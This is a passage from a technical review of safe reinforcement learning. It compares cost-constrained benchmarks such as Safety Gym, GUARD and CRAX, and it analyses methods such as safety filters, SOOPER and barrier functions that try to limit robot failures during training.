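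The Lagrangian agents got almost no return with Doggo, the four-legged robot. PPO without a constraint could make Doggo walk, and the Lagrangian agents could avoid hazards with the simpler robots while keeping between 35% and 57% of PPO's return, but they could not learn to walk and avoid hazards at the same time. Doggo's design is one plausible reason. Its builders chose the body so that random movements would keep it upright and carry it some distance, so it runs into hazards before the agent has learned to steer. The weight on cost then rises, and standing still becomes the best policy the agent can find.

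Adding more dangers also lowered the return of TRPO-Lagrangian, from 0.509 on the nine easier environments to 0.153 on the nine harder ones, while its excess cost stayed low. Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand and warn that better settings might improve these figures.

### Bullet-Safety-Gym and safety at the end of training

CPO did not perform poorly on every benchmark. *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) is a suite built on a free physics engine at a time when Safety Gym's engine required a licence. It combines four robots (a ball, a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant") with four tasks: circling inside a safety zone, collecting apples without touching bombs, reaching a series of goals past obstacles, and running between two boundaries without breaking a speed limit. On the running task, an ant trained without constraints incurred almost 39 times the permitted cost.

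The final policies of CPO and the Lagrangian version of TRPO each met the cost limit on 13 of the 16 combinations. Lagrangian TRPO had the best result of the four constrained algorithms on 10. Gronauer thinks CPO did well because he gradually reduced the agent's random actions to zero. He also switched random actions off for the final test and chose the best of several settings for each task, which should help every algorithm.

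These figures describe only the finished policy. Gronauer left exploration during training out of scope because a policy that learns in a simulator needs to be safe only once it runs on a real machine. However, his training curves showed that every algorithm had violations during training, and he concluded that methods of this type may be unsuitable for safe exploration with real robots.

### Speed limits in Safety-Gymnasium

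*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends Safety Gym with tasks for several robots at once and tasks where the agent learns from images. It comes with SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms that the project page, *safety gymnasium*, describes as a tool for validation.

It also has a set of speed-limit tasks. A robot earns reward for running forwards and incurs a cost for each step on which it moves too fast, above 2.62 metres per second for the ant. There are no obstacles, so the agent doesn't have to discover where the danger is. Reward and cost also conflict much more directly, because both depend on the robot's speed. Good results on these tasks are weak evidence that an agent can explore unfamiliar surroundings safely.

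Researchers sometimes run the suite with different settings. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) follows two earlier papers in making each simulated time step 2.5 times as long, to speed up learning. A robot that normally takes 25 steps to cross a hazard would take about 10, so the same path incurs a cost of about 10 instead of 25. Scores from the two settings are therefore not comparable, even with the same budget.

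### GUARD and a budget of zero

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) widened the range of robots to include arms, a drone and a humanoid, with 72 combinations of robot, task and danger. In some of the new tasks, the robot has to chase moving targets or keep them out of a protected area. The benchmark also added ghosts, danger zones that move slowly towards the robot, so it can't avoid them by staying still as it can with fixed hazards. When ghosts replaced fixed hazards, the cost of unconstrained TRPO rose significantly for every robot.

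GUARD also sets the cost budget to zero. CPO and the Lagrangian methods reduced cost but rarely reached zero violations. A zero budget is awkward for a Lagrangian method partly because the measured cost can never be below the budget, so the penalty weight λ can rise but never fall. Even one episode that incurs cost early in training raises the penalty permanently, and after enough such episodes the agent may stop attempting the task.

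Zhao and colleagues also tested methods that correct each action before the robot takes it. These methods spent the first third of training running TRPO without any constraint to gather data about danger. On a real robot, the harm done in that phase would count. The paper's conclusions about these methods are hard to reconcile. Zhao and colleagues say in one passage that the methods reduce cost more than CPO and the Lagrangian methods do, but in another, based on four of the test combinations, they rank them last for safety. The methods did well with arms and drones and badly with the ant, so the ranking probably depends on which robots are included in the average.

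### Learning from images

Lidar readings that identify each kind of object make an agent's task easier. *HASARD* (2025) instead gives its agents only a first-person view, in environments built on the video game *Doom*. The tasks have three levels of difficulty and two sets of actions, and they require agents to judge distances and predict what will happen next. Maps of where the agent goes at each stage of training show how its behaviour changes. Agents can also train on the easier levels before moving to the harder ones.

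Later results suggest that learning from images makes it harder both to earn reward and to stay within the cost budget. Tomilin, who also led the work on *HASARD*, and his co-authors on CRAX trained four algorithms on small colour images instead of lidar and position readings. On five of CRAX's eight tasks, none of the algorithms, including unconstrained PPO, learned a meaningful policy. On the other three, every method earned less reward than it had with lidar and position readings, and the constrained methods had more trouble staying within the budget.

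### CRAX

CRAX, released in June 2026, involves the most training of these tests. Tomilin and colleagues based its navigation and speed tasks on Safety-Gymnasium and added four new tasks. The table lists the robot they used for each task in their main tests and how the hardest of three levels differs from the easiest.

| Task and robot | Aim | What incurs a cost | Level 1 to level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
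| Goal, Point | Reach a series of goals | Entering danger zones or hitting solid obstacles | 12 zones; then 12 zones and 8 obstacles |
| Push, Point | Push a block into a goal | As in Goal | Goal stands still; then moves |
| Circle, Point | Keep circling at a set radius | Leaving the permitted area or entering a danger zone | Area shrinks; 2 danger zones appear |
| Velocity, Humanoid | Run forwards | Each step above the speed limit | 1.41 m/s; then 0.71 m/s |
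| Height, Humanoid | Move forwards | Rising above a height limit | 1.30 m; then 1.00 m |
| Pathway, two-legged Walker | Walk along a path | Putting a foot in a danger zone, or falling | Gaps of up to 6 m between zones; then 2 m |
| Lift, six-legged Spider | Walk forwards | Touching the floor with a restricted foot | 2 restricted feet; then 4 |
| Reach, two-link arm | Reach a target | Any part of the arm crossing a danger zone | 4 zones; then 10 |

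Every task has a cost budget of 25 per episode, but episodes last from 200 steps in Reach to 2,000 in Push, Pathway and Velocity. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, the budget allows a robot arm to be unsafe for up to 12.5% of its steps, but a running humanoid for only 1.25%.

Tomilin and colleagues trained each algorithm with ten seeds for 500 million steps, 50 times as many as Safety Gym used for its simpler robots. CRAX makes such long runs practical by running thousands of copies of a task at once on a graphics processor. On three tasks that exist in both suites, CRAX's top speed was 25 to 180 times Safety-Gymnasium's. The full set of tests took two weeks on a single processor, and Tomilin and colleagues estimate that Safety-Gymnasium would have needed close to a year.

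CRAX checks that its faster simulator behaves like the older one by training an ant with PPO-Lagrangian on the speed-limit task in both. The ant reached a return of almost 3,000 in each, with a cost that fluctuated around 25. In CRAX, it needed about half as many steps and overshot the cost limit less. The navigation tasks in CRAX are deliberately harder than the originals, so their scores are not comparable.

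### Wins and safe percentages

Tomilin and colleagues compared PPO with seven algorithms that account for costs. PPO with a penalty subtracts a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward. PPO-Lagrangian and PPO-PID work as described above. PPO-Sauté gives the agent its remaining budget as an extra input. P3O multiplies its penalty while the agent is over the limit. FOCOPS limits both the size of each update and the expected cost. CRPO improves reward when the estimated cost is within the budget and otherwise reduces cost.

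A method wins a task if it has the highest return among those with a cost below 25. With eight tasks at three levels, there are 24 possible wins.

| Method | Wins | Safe, level 1 | Safe, level 2 | Safe, level 3 | Safe overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2 | 25% | 12% | 0% | 12% |
| PPO with penalty | 1 | 88% | 38% | 25% | 50% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 88% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| PPO-PID | 1 | 100% | 50% | 88% | 79% |
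| PPO-Sauté | 1 | 38% | 25% | 12% | 25% |
| P3O | 8 | 62% | 75% | 75% | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 75% | 88% | 88% | 83% |
| CRPO | 3 | 75% | 62% | 38% | 58% |

PPO-Lagrangian was the most reliable at staying within the budget, and P3O and FOCOPS won most often. PPO-Lagrangian's safety came with lower returns, as in Safety Gym. On the hardest version of Goal, its return was 7, compared with 56 for P3O, and both were safe.

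Because the cut-off at 25 is strict, tiny differences in cost decide some of these results. On the easiest version of Goal, PPO-Lagrangian won with a return of 34.3 and an average cost of 24.9. FOCOPS had the highest return of any method, 37.2, but its average cost of 25.1 counted as unsafe, and it would have won if costs of up to 25.5 had counted as safe.

On the two harder versions of Goal, FOCOPS earned more than twice as much reward as PPO, which ignores costs, even though safety is usually assumed to reduce reward. These levels contain solid obstacles, which probably slow down a robot that keeps running into them, so avoiding them may increase reward as well as reduce cost.

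### Walking with some feet in the air

In Lift, a six-legged robot must walk while keeping certain feet off the floor. Each restricted foot that touches the floor adds to the cost for that time step. At level 1, the robot must raise two diagonally opposite feet and walk on the other four. At level 2 it has three legs to walk on, and at level 3 it must balance on only the middle pair.

PPO learned to walk normally on all its feet, with a return of 16.8 and a cost of 59.5 at level 1. P3O learned a gait with almost the same return, 16.6, but a cost of only 12.1. At level 2, P3O's return was still 13.6, while PPO-Lagrangian's fell to 4.9.

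At level 3, PPO had a return of 15.6 and a cost of 136. Every method that stayed within the budget had a return of 0.1 or less and a cost between 1 and 2. These agents kept their feet off the floor by hardly walking. They still count as safe, which raises their safe percentages, and P3O gets one of its eight wins here because its return was 0.1 and the others had 0.0. All the methods failed on this task, though the table makes some of them look successful.

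### Over the limit while learning

Tomilin and colleagues also examined how four algorithms behaved during training on the easiest level. On Humanoid Velocity, PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O exceeded the budget before ending within it, while FOCOPS stayed within it throughout. P3O had the largest overshoot, which averaged more than the budget itself over the whole of training.

FOCOPS stayed within the budget on this task largely because it barely learned to run. Its final return was 228, compared with 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian. None of the four methods learned a good running gait without breaking the speed limit during training. Outside this comparison, CRPO finished slightly over the budget, at 29, and PPO-Sauté finished far over it, at about 480.

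On Push and Circle, all four methods noticeably exceeded the cost limit. Tomilin and colleagues explain that an agent has to discover which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid it. Wherever PPO-PID or PPO-Lagrangian overshot the limit, PPO-PID overshot it by less, which fits its purpose of damping swings in the penalty.

PPO met the budget on two easy tasks, Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway, with final costs of 20 and 15. None of the four methods ever exceeded the limit on these tasks, so differences in return reveal little about how well each method handles constraints. With costs under budget, the weight in PPO-Lagrangian should stay near zero and the method should behave much like PPO. However, it earned 2,793 on Height, while PPO earned 5,230. Chance or brief violations in single batches of data could explain the gap. PPO's two wins come from these same tasks, at levels where its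 cost was below 25.

Practice on easier levels helped on some of the hardest tasks, including Pathway and Height, but not on Goal. Tomilin and colleagues also tried starting from a PPO agent that had already learned the task without regard for cost. On Reach, three of the four methods they tested this way failed to get back within the budget. An agent that learns the task before it learns safety may therefore keep its unsafe habits, in addition to the harm it does in the first phase.

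### Do minor contacts say anything about catastrophes?

A robot in these suites can drive through a hazard, use up a little of its cost budget and continue. Its only irreversible mistakes are falls that end an episode, and even then the simulator starts another. There are good reasons to doubt that this tests whether an agent would avoid a catastrophe.

An agent that maximises return under a cost budget should use the budget whenever incurring cost increases return, and the CRAX agents did so. On the easiest version of Goal, five of the constrained methods ended with average costs between 24.8 and 25.2. This is the correct solution if each unit of cost is a scratch on the paint, but if each unit were a broken robot, the same policy would break about 25 robots per episode on average.

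The agents also learn about danger by encountering it. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that standard algorithms that keep no record of past experience "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them," and most of the methods in CRAX are of this type. With 1,000-step episodes and a cost of 1 per unsafe step, the budget would allow 12.5 million unsafe steps in a CRAX training run, 50 times as many as for Safety Gym's simpler robots.

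The same methods would not prevent catastrophes even with a much smaller budget. Suppose the budget is one catastrophe in 10,000 episodes and a Lagrangian agent updates its policy after every 30 episodes, as the simpler robots did in Safety Gym. An agent exactly at its limit has a catastrophe in about one batch out of 333. In the other 332 batches the measured cost is zero, so the penalty weight λ drifts down. In the batch with the catastrophe, the measured cost is 1/30, which is 333 times the budget, and λ jumps, but only after the catastrophe has happened.

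Tests with smaller budgets gave similar results. In Gronauer's apple-collecting task, the limit is only 0.2 per episode, and costs arise only when the robot touches a bomb. The Lagrangian method, which performed best overall in his tests, exceeded this limit with two of the four robots. Most methods failed to meet GUARD's zero budget. *SB-TRPO* (2025) also sets the budget to zero for the existing algorithms it tests on Safety-Gymnasium, and reports how likely each one is to be safe. Its results table highlights the best scores only among methods that are safe at least 50% of the time. This threshold is a sensible way to exclude useless policies, but it is far lower than anyone would accept if a violation were catastrophic.

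Graded costs are useful because they make progress measurable. Suppose one agent averages 50 unsafe steps per episode and another averages 25, and individual episodes typically vary by about 30 either way. A hundred episodes each are plenty to show which agent is safer. If the agents instead caused a catastrophe in 2 and 1 out of 10,000 episodes, a hundred episodes would almost certainly show none for either, and it would take something like 120,000 episodes each to be reasonably sure which was safer. A benchmark that counted only catastrophes would therefore give researchers almost no information about whether a new idea had helped. The learning algorithm also can't improve using a signal it almost never receives.

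Tomilin and colleagues argue that a benchmark should be neither so easy that it is solved immediately nor so hard that no method makes progress. They also point out that a self-driving car among unpredictable pedestrians cannot be perfectly safe, so the aim is to reduce unsafe behaviour, whereas a nuclear reactor leaves no margin for error. CRAX therefore lets users change the cost budget. PPO-Lagrangian adapted when they lowered the budget from 25 to 15, which is still far above what a reactor would allow. But the reward it lost was much larger than the reward it gained when they raised the budget from 25 to 35.

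Graded costs could also stand in for catastrophes if minor contacts and disasters rise and fall together. Ray and colleagues defend constraints using a safety-engineering view that treats an unsafe step as exposure to risk. If each unsafe step has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, an agent that takes 25 per episode causes one disaster every 40,000 episodes on average, and halving its cost also halves its disasters.

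The argument depends on unsafe steps being about equally risky, and a budget gives the agent no incentive to keep them that way. Suppose one route runs along the edge of a hazard for 20 steps, each with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, and another crosses the path of a heavy vehicle for 2 steps, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance. An agent that only counts unsafe steps will prefer the second route, which has a tenth of the cost but a hundred times the risk.

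Some of the CRAX tasks reduce this problem by assigning higher costs to worse contacts. In Pathway, the cost grows with the square of how far the foot goes into the danger zone, so a step a tenth of the way to the centre incurs a hundredth of the cost of a step at the centre. This works only if the designer knows how harm grows with depth. If the shallower step is harmless and the deeper one breaks an ankle, the same total cost could come from 25 broken ankles or 2,500 harmless steps.

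Researchers could test whether a benchmark suite's costs track catastrophic risk by adding a rare, irreversible failure, keeping it out of the cost budget and counting it separately. They could then check whether the methods with the lowest cost also had the fewest of these failures. Neither Safety Gym nor CRAX reports such a count, so the link between their costs and catastrophic risk remains an assumption.

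## Methods that reduce failures during learning

A Lagrangian method raises its penalty only after the agent has exceeded its budget, so it reacts to harm that has already happened. Other methods act earlier by estimating how dangerous an action is before the agent takes it, replacing dangerous actions, or keeping the agent close to behaviour that its designers know to be safe. Their failure counts range from zero to more than 100,000, but the methods start with very different amounts of knowledge.

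### Learned estimates of danger

Safety critics, like the one in MESA, estimate the risk of each action, and the agent picks another action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The estimates are least reliable for actions that the agent has rarely tried. If an untried action has a 20% risk and the critic estimates it at 2%, an agent with a 10% threshold will take the action.

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train the critic to overestimate risk. Training raises its estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions that appear in the data. The critic therefore rates actions that the policy favours but has rarely tried as riskier than it would from the data alone. They prove that after each policy update, with high probability, the expected chance of failure is at most the designer's limit plus an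 error term. The proof requires small updates, and the error term shrinks as the agent collects more data, so the bound is weakest early in training.

Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) point out in *Safe-Support Q-Learning* that safety critics have to be trained on unsafe transitions before they can estimate risk. Like the fear model, a critic can therefore reduce repeated failures but cannot prevent the first ones, unless someone supplies records of earlier failures.

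### Human blocking and recovery policies

Early in training, a person can supply the judgement that the agent lacks. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person watch an agent learn Atari games for about four hours and block catastrophic actions. A network then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over. When the catastrophes were simple, this prevented all of them without harming the agent's learning. When they were more complex, some still happened, because the agent found situations in which the network failed to block them.

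This takes more human work when catastrophes are rarer. Suppose the network needs 1,000 examples of blocked actions, the agent attempts one catastrophe in every 10,000 actions, and the person spends one second on each action. Collecting the examples then takes 10 million seconds, or about 116 days without a break.

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) replaces dangerous actions with actions from a recovery policy. The main policy learns only to earn reward, and the recovery policy takes over when a safety critic predicts a violation. The critic and the recovery policy first learn from a dataset that contains violations, as in MESA.

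### Safety filters

A safety filter checks every action the agent proposes and replaces those that could lead to a failure. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter does not lower the reward the agent can eventually reach. Many researchers had believed that a safety filter must slow learning or lower the final reward.

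Their definition starts with the largest set of states from which some policy can keep the agent safe forever. In the terms used for the gas turbine, this set contains every state that is not supercritical. An action is safe if it has no chance of taking the agent out of the set. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and never changes a safe action.

The slippery version of the cliff grid shows how strict this is. On the starting square, the filter would allow only a move left, into the wall. A player moving up could slide to the right, into the cliff, while a player moving left can only stay in place or slide up. On the squares directly above the cliff, the filter would allow only "up", because a player moving left or right could slide down into the cliff.

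The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. After filtering, the actions that can occur in a state are exactly the safe ones, so the best policy in the filtered environment earns as much reward as the best policy that never fails. An ordinary learning algorithm that would converge without the filter also converges with it, provided it still explores enough. The proof also requires every episode to start inside the safe set.

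This is consistent with the earlier example of the untried action that might be fatal. A perfect filter blocks that action if and only if it is fatal, so the filter must already encode whether it is.

The agent may not learn which actions are dangerous. If it proposes driving into a wall and the filter brakes instead, the agent receives the reward for braking, so training doesn't teach it to stop proposing the collision. Its policy may therefore be unsafe without the filter, which is why Oh and colleagues keep the same filter in place after training.

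### Checking by simulation or by a learned estimate

Computing an exact filter becomes impractical beyond about six continuous state variables, and the robot in the experiments has 40 or 72 sensor readings, depending on the task. Oh and colleagues therefore trained a fallback policy to avoid failures and a network that estimates how safe each situation is, then built two filters.

The rollout filter works as follows:

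1. The agent's policy proposes an action.
2. The filter simulates that action, followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy.
3. If the simulated robot reaches a safe stop, the real robot may take the proposed action.
4. If not, the robot takes the fallback policy's action instead.

Each accepted action leaves the robot with a tested way to stop. If its next proposed action fails the check, the robot can use the fallback policy to follow the path the filter tested when it accepted the previous action. A poor fallback policy makes the filter reject more actions, but it does not make an accepted action unsafe. All of this holds only if the simulation correctly predicts what the robot will do.

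The value filter skips the simulation. It accepts an action if the learned safety estimate is high enough and otherwise uses the fallback policy.

The tests used the two-wheeled Car robot from Safety-Gymnasium. In the goal task, it had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or crossing a surrounding wall. In the circle task, it had to drive fast around a circle inside a wall. The walls and pillars stayed in the same places, which makes these tasks easier than those in Safety Gym, where layouts are random. The researchers trained each method with five seeds, for 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task, and counted every violation during training.

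The rollout filter had no violations on either task. The value filter had some, but fewer than CPO or SAC, an ordinary algorithm whose only incentive to avoid violations was that they ended the episode. Both filters used the same kind of learned fallback policy, so the difference probably comes from how they checked actions. The value filter's learned estimate was sometimes wrong, while the rollout filter's simulation revealed the same kind of mistake before the robot made it.

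The filtered agents also matched or exceeded the return of the others. On the circle task, the agent with the rollout filter learned fastest and ended with the highest return. This task rewards moving fast close to the wall, so an unfiltered agent often crosses the wall and loses the rest of its episode. On the goal task, where many direct routes are safe, the filter affected learning speed less.

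However, the violation counts exclude the fallback policy's earlier training, which took 2 million steps, 20 times as many as the agent's training on the goal task. If the fallback policy failed once in every 1,000 steps while it learned, that training would add 2,000 failures to the total. The researchers also tried several thresholds for the value filter and kept the one with the best return and fewest violations, so the filter's count excludes violations from that search.

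These failures happened in simulation, so they did no damage. A filter can also serve many tasks. Oh and colleagues note that a designer has to build it only once, as long as the physics and the definition of failure stay the same. If the filter were used for 100 tasks, 2,000 failures would average 20 per task.

### Keeping a safe policy in reserve

A designer who cannot build a filter may still have a cautious policy that works. Wendl and colleagues call this a policy prior, and their algorithm, SOOPER, uses it to keep the agent safe and to help it learn. They tested priors from a simulator with the wrong physics and priors from recorded data.

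At every step, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes its proposed action and then follows the prior. The agent may take the action only if

cost so far + estimated cost to come < budget

Suppose the budget is 25, the agent has accumulated a cost of 12, and there is no discounting. The agent proposes an action with an estimated cost of 2, after which the prior policy would add 7. The total would be 21, so the agent may proceed, which raises its accumulated cost to 14. Its next proposal has an estimated remaining cost of 12, which would bring the total to 26. This exceeds the budget, so the prior policy takes over and the expected total stays at 21.

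SOOPER estimates cost using an ensemble of networks that predict the effects of actions, and it raises the estimate where their predictions differ. The prior therefore takes over earlier in unfamiliar places. As the agent collects data, the predictions differ less and the agent can act for longer before the prior takes over.

The agent practises in its learned model, where its mistakes are harmless. A simulated run ends when the prior would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward the prior would earn from there. If the prior would earn 40 and the agent can find a safe route worth 60, it learns to avoid the handover. SAILR, an earlier method by Wagener and colleagues, also ends runs at an intervention, but the designer has to choose that final reward by hand.

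SOOPER also gives a bonus for visiting states where the networks disagree, because the best policy may initially look unsafe only as a result of the model's uncertainty. Some earlier methods first explored without regard to reward to enlarge the set of safe policies, then learned the task. SOOPER explores and learns the task at the same time, which lets Wendl and colleagues prove that its regret grows sublinearly while, with high probability, the expected cost of every episode stays within the budget.

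The proof requires that, from every state, the prior's expected future cost be no higher than that of the best safe policy. This includes states that the prior would never visit but the learning agent might reach. The proof also assumes that the environment changes smoothly, with known limits on how fast, and that the true physics always lies within the model's estimated range of error. Each episode ends with a reset, so the guarantee does not cover an agent whose failures are permanent.

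Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with SAILR and two standard methods for constrained problems on five simulated tasks. On each task, all four methods started with the same prior policy, which had been trained under different physics. They report the highest cost measured at any point in training, using averages over 128 runs, which can obscure a single disastrous run. Only SOOPER stayed within the cost limit on every task, and its reward roughly matched or exceeded that of any other method that stayed within the limit.

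In another test, the prior came from 2 million recorded steps of a Safety Gym task in which the Point robot drives to goals. SOOPER again improved on the prior without exceeding the limit. This result does not count unsafe steps taken during the recording. If the robot had averaged 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, the recording would contain 50,000 of them.

### Learning only from safe behaviour

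Lim and colleagues go further and let only a safe policy collect the data. This behaviour policy need not be good at the task, but it must vary its actions enough for the agent to learn from them. The agent learns the value of each action from this data, then forms a better policy.

An agent that never sees a failure has no evidence that anything is dangerous. On the cliff grid, the agent loses 1 point for every move. An agent trained with ordinary Q-learning only on safe moves would therefore step into the cliff, because that step would still have its initial value of 0, which is higher than the learned value of any safe move.

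To prevent this, Lim and colleagues change how Q-learning values the next state. Instead of using the value of the best action, they use

λ × ln( Σ π_b(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ) )

where Q(a) is the estimated value of action a, π_b(a) is the probability that the behaviour policy chooses it, and λ controls how strongly the agent stays with that policy. They also mix in a small chance of every action so that no probability in this formula is zero. This affects only the calculation, not the actions used to collect data.

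Suppose the behaviour policy in this formula picks a familiar action 99% of the time and an untried one 1% of the time. The familiar action has an estimated value of 10, the untried one has an estimated value of 12, and λ = 1. Ordinary Q-learning would value the state at 12. The new formula gives ln(0.99 × e¹⁰ + 0.01 × e¹²), or about 10.06, and the resulting policy chooses the untried action only about 7% of the time. If the estimate for the untried action is 16, that probability rises to about 80%. The method can therefore correct small overestimates, but a large one still makes the finished policy likely to choose a dangerous action unless λ is also large.

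One test was FrozenLake, a 4 × 4 grid with holes. The researchers built the behaviour policy by giving zero probability to moves into holes and higher probability to moves along the best paths, so they supplied the location of every danger and much of the solution. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, so an untried action with a value of 0 never has a higher value than a safe one. The test therefore cannot show whether the method would handle the cliff grid's negative rewards.

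In cartpole, a lean of more than 9° counted as unsafe, although the episode ended only at 12°. The safe data came from a PID controller, a standard formula that corrects the pole based on the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. In some versions of the method, a network imitated this controller with added randomness and collected data as the agent trained. In others, the agent learned from a fixed set of safe recordings.

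The method learned to balance the pole for the full 500 steps when it could only push left or right, while most of the other algorithms failed or were unstable when given the same behaviour policy. It became too cautious and performed poorly when it could choose from a continuous range of forces and had only the recordings to learn from. The successes show that the agent can recover a good policy from noisy or limited examples. However, a PID controller can already keep the pole upright, so the test does not show that the agent can discover something its designers did not know.

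The published safety figures also describe the learned policies rather than failures during data collection. Lim and colleagues saved results every 100 episodes of training, grouped them by return, and compared how often the policies in each group let the pole lean past 9°. Their method had lower rates than the others at most levels of return. The number of failures during training depends instead on the behaviour policy. They assume this policy is safe, but acknowledge that in practice it may have a small chance of reaching an unsafe state.

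### Barriers built from recorded motion

A barrier function assigns a number to each state and separates safe states from unsafe ones. Narava, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *CAPSULE*, use a control barrier function h that is positive in safe states, for example the distance to an obstacle. At each step, the agent must satisfy

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × h(current state)

With α = 0.1, a robot 1 metre from an obstacle must still be at least 0.9 metres away after the next step, then 0.81, and so on. The robot can approach the obstacle, but more and more slowly.

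Checking this condition requires predicting the next state. CAPSULE trains an ensemble of networks to do this, using recorded movements, before the agent starts training. It assumes that the change in state depends linearly on the action, so calculating the smallest correction that satisfies the condition takes little computation. Another network learns to imitate past corrections, so the agent gradually needs fewer new ones. When no action satisfies the condition, CAPSULE relaxes it and adds a large penalty to keep the relaxation small.

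Narava and colleagues report significantly fewer violations than other methods on continuous-control tasks, with comparable returns, but their margin for error omits how much the networks disagree with one another. They subtract only a multiple of the average noise that the networks predict. Suppose one network predicts a distance of 0.2 from an obstacle and another predicts 0.8, each with a noise of 0.05. The average distance is 0.5, and a margin of twice the noise lowers it to 0.4, even though one network predicts half that distance. Such disagreement is most likely in places that the recordings do not cover, where the agent most needs the margin.

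### Barriers learned during exploration

*Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* starts with less. Its method, KBSE, has no model of the robot, no recorded data and no safe policy. The designer supplies only a rule that identifies unsafe states, such as a minimum height for a walking robot. The method then learns a barrier function B during exploration. Here, low values are safe, and B must meet these conditions:

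- B is at most η at the start.
- B is at least ν in every unsafe state, where ν is larger than η.
- B rises by at most c per step on average.

After T steps, the average value of B is then at most η + cT. Because B is never negative, it can only rarely be far above its average, and a theorem from 1967 gives

Pr(the agent reaches an unsafe state within T steps) ≤ (η + cT) / ν

For an episode of 1,000 steps with ν = 1, η = 0.01 and c = 0.00003, the chance of failure is at most 4%. If c is 0.001, the bound is 101%, which guarantees nothing. The barrier therefore has to stay almost constant over time for the bound to be useful in long episodes.

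KBSE labels stored states as safe or unsafe and fits the barrier B to them. It estimates how B changes by comparing each state and action with similar ones in its records, and adds an allowance for error. In most tasks, it rebuilds B every 10,000 steps.

The algorithm corrects actions only when the agent is already in an unsafe state, although the abstract describes an agent that changes unsafe actions into safe ones. It then fits a simple local model to 500 recorded steps and looks for the action closest to the agent's own choice that should bring B back down. This can shorten a violation, but it cannot prevent the agent from entering an unsafe state.

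The results include a count of violations during training for each of seven simulated tasks. The percentages below are calculated on the assumption that each violation is one time step.

| Task | Training steps | Violations | Share of steps | Guaranteed chance of a safe episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 50,000 | 4,211 | 8.4% | 64.3% |
| Mountain car | 50,000 | 342 | 0.7% | 57.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 200,000 | 24 | 0.01% | 97.2% |
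| Hopper, one leg | 600,000 | 5,250 | 0.9% | 95.8% |
| Walker, two legs | 600,000 | 7,289 | 1.2% | 91.5% |
| Ant, four legs | 600,000 | 105,113 | 17.5% | 72.9% |
| Humanoid | 1,000,000 | 923 | 0.1% | 87.2% |

The guarantee applies to the finished policy, so even when the guaranteed probability is high, the agent can still commit thousands of violations during training. The study gives no counts of training violations for the four Lagrangian methods in the comparison, on the grounds that their formulation does not permit a set amount of violation. But it is possible to count how often an agent enters an unsafe state under any algorithm, and without those counts the study cannot show that KBSE made exploration safer.

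Loosening the definition of failure also reduced violations, by more than any change to the algorithm in the study. On Hopper, lowering the minimum height from 0.8 to 0.75 metres cut violations from 3,745 to 2,155, and lowering it to 0.7 metres cut them to zero. The main results list 5,250 violations for the 0.8-metre limit, and the difference is unexplained.

In separate tests of the finished policies, KBSE had the highest reward on four tasks and tied for the highest on a fifth, with zero cost on all five. On the ant, its reward was 5,820, while the best Lagrangian method had a reward of 1,404 and an average cost of 50. On the pendulum and mountain car, KBSE had neither the highest reward nor the lowest cost.

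All the average costs and episode lengths are multiples of 0.2, which suggests that each average covers only five episodes. After five episodes without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. In that case, the mathematical guarantee would be stronger evidence than the test results, if its assumptions hold.

The exact probabilities may be wrong. The paper states a confidence of 99.999%, but its own formula gives only about 99.3% with the appendix's allowance for error, apparently because of a logarithm to the wrong base. The printed formula for c also takes the minimum over all states, although the condition has to hold in the worst state. If the code does the same, the true guarantees could be much weaker than those in the table.

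### More knowledge or better learning

The next table shows how much each method is given before its failures are counted. The counts cannot be used to rank the methods because they come from different tasks with different definitions of failure.

| Method | Knowledge at the start | Failures in training | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout filter (Oh and colleagues) | Definition of failure, simulation of the robot, trained fallback policy | 0 on two tasks, excluding the fallback policy's training | Equal to or above unfiltered SAC |
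| Value filter (Oh and colleagues) | Definition of failure, trained fallback policy and safety estimate | Some, but fewer than SAC and CPO | About equal to unfiltered SAC |
| SOOPER (Wendl and colleagues) | Safe policy from a simulator or recorded data | No count; highest average cost within the limit on five tasks | At least about equal to other methods within the limit |
| Safe-support Q-learning (Lim and colleagues) | Hand-built controller or safe recordings | No count; assumes that data collection is safe | Full score on cartpole with two actions, low with continuous force and recordings only |
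| KBSE (*Kernel-Based Safe Exploration*) | Rule that identifies unsafe states | 24 to 105,113 on seven tasks | Highest on four tasks, equal highest on one |

Comparisons within each study are more informative than comparisons between studies. The two filters had the same kind of fallback policy, but only the one that could simulate each action's result had no violations. Knowledge of the robot's physics prevented the failures that the learned estimate had missed.

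In the study by Lim and colleagues, the learning algorithm has almost no influence on safety during training because all the algorithms learn from the same behaviour policy. A better algorithm can produce a better or safer final policy, but it does not change the number of failures during data collection.

The comparison by Wendl and colleagues is the best evidence that the algorithm matters too. All four methods received the same prior policy, but only SOOPER stayed within the limit everywhere. The two standard methods started from the prior and then changed it, which can make it unsafe. SOOPER left the prior unchanged and returned to it when the risk grew. CARL's driving test gave similar evidence on a smaller scale.

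Zero or near-zero failure counts therefore come mainly from knowledge that someone supplied at the start. Better learning uses that knowledge more fully and can earn more reward without causing more failures, but it has not replaced the knowledge in any of these tests. KBSE, which started with the least knowledge, had to enter unsafe states thousands of times on most tasks.

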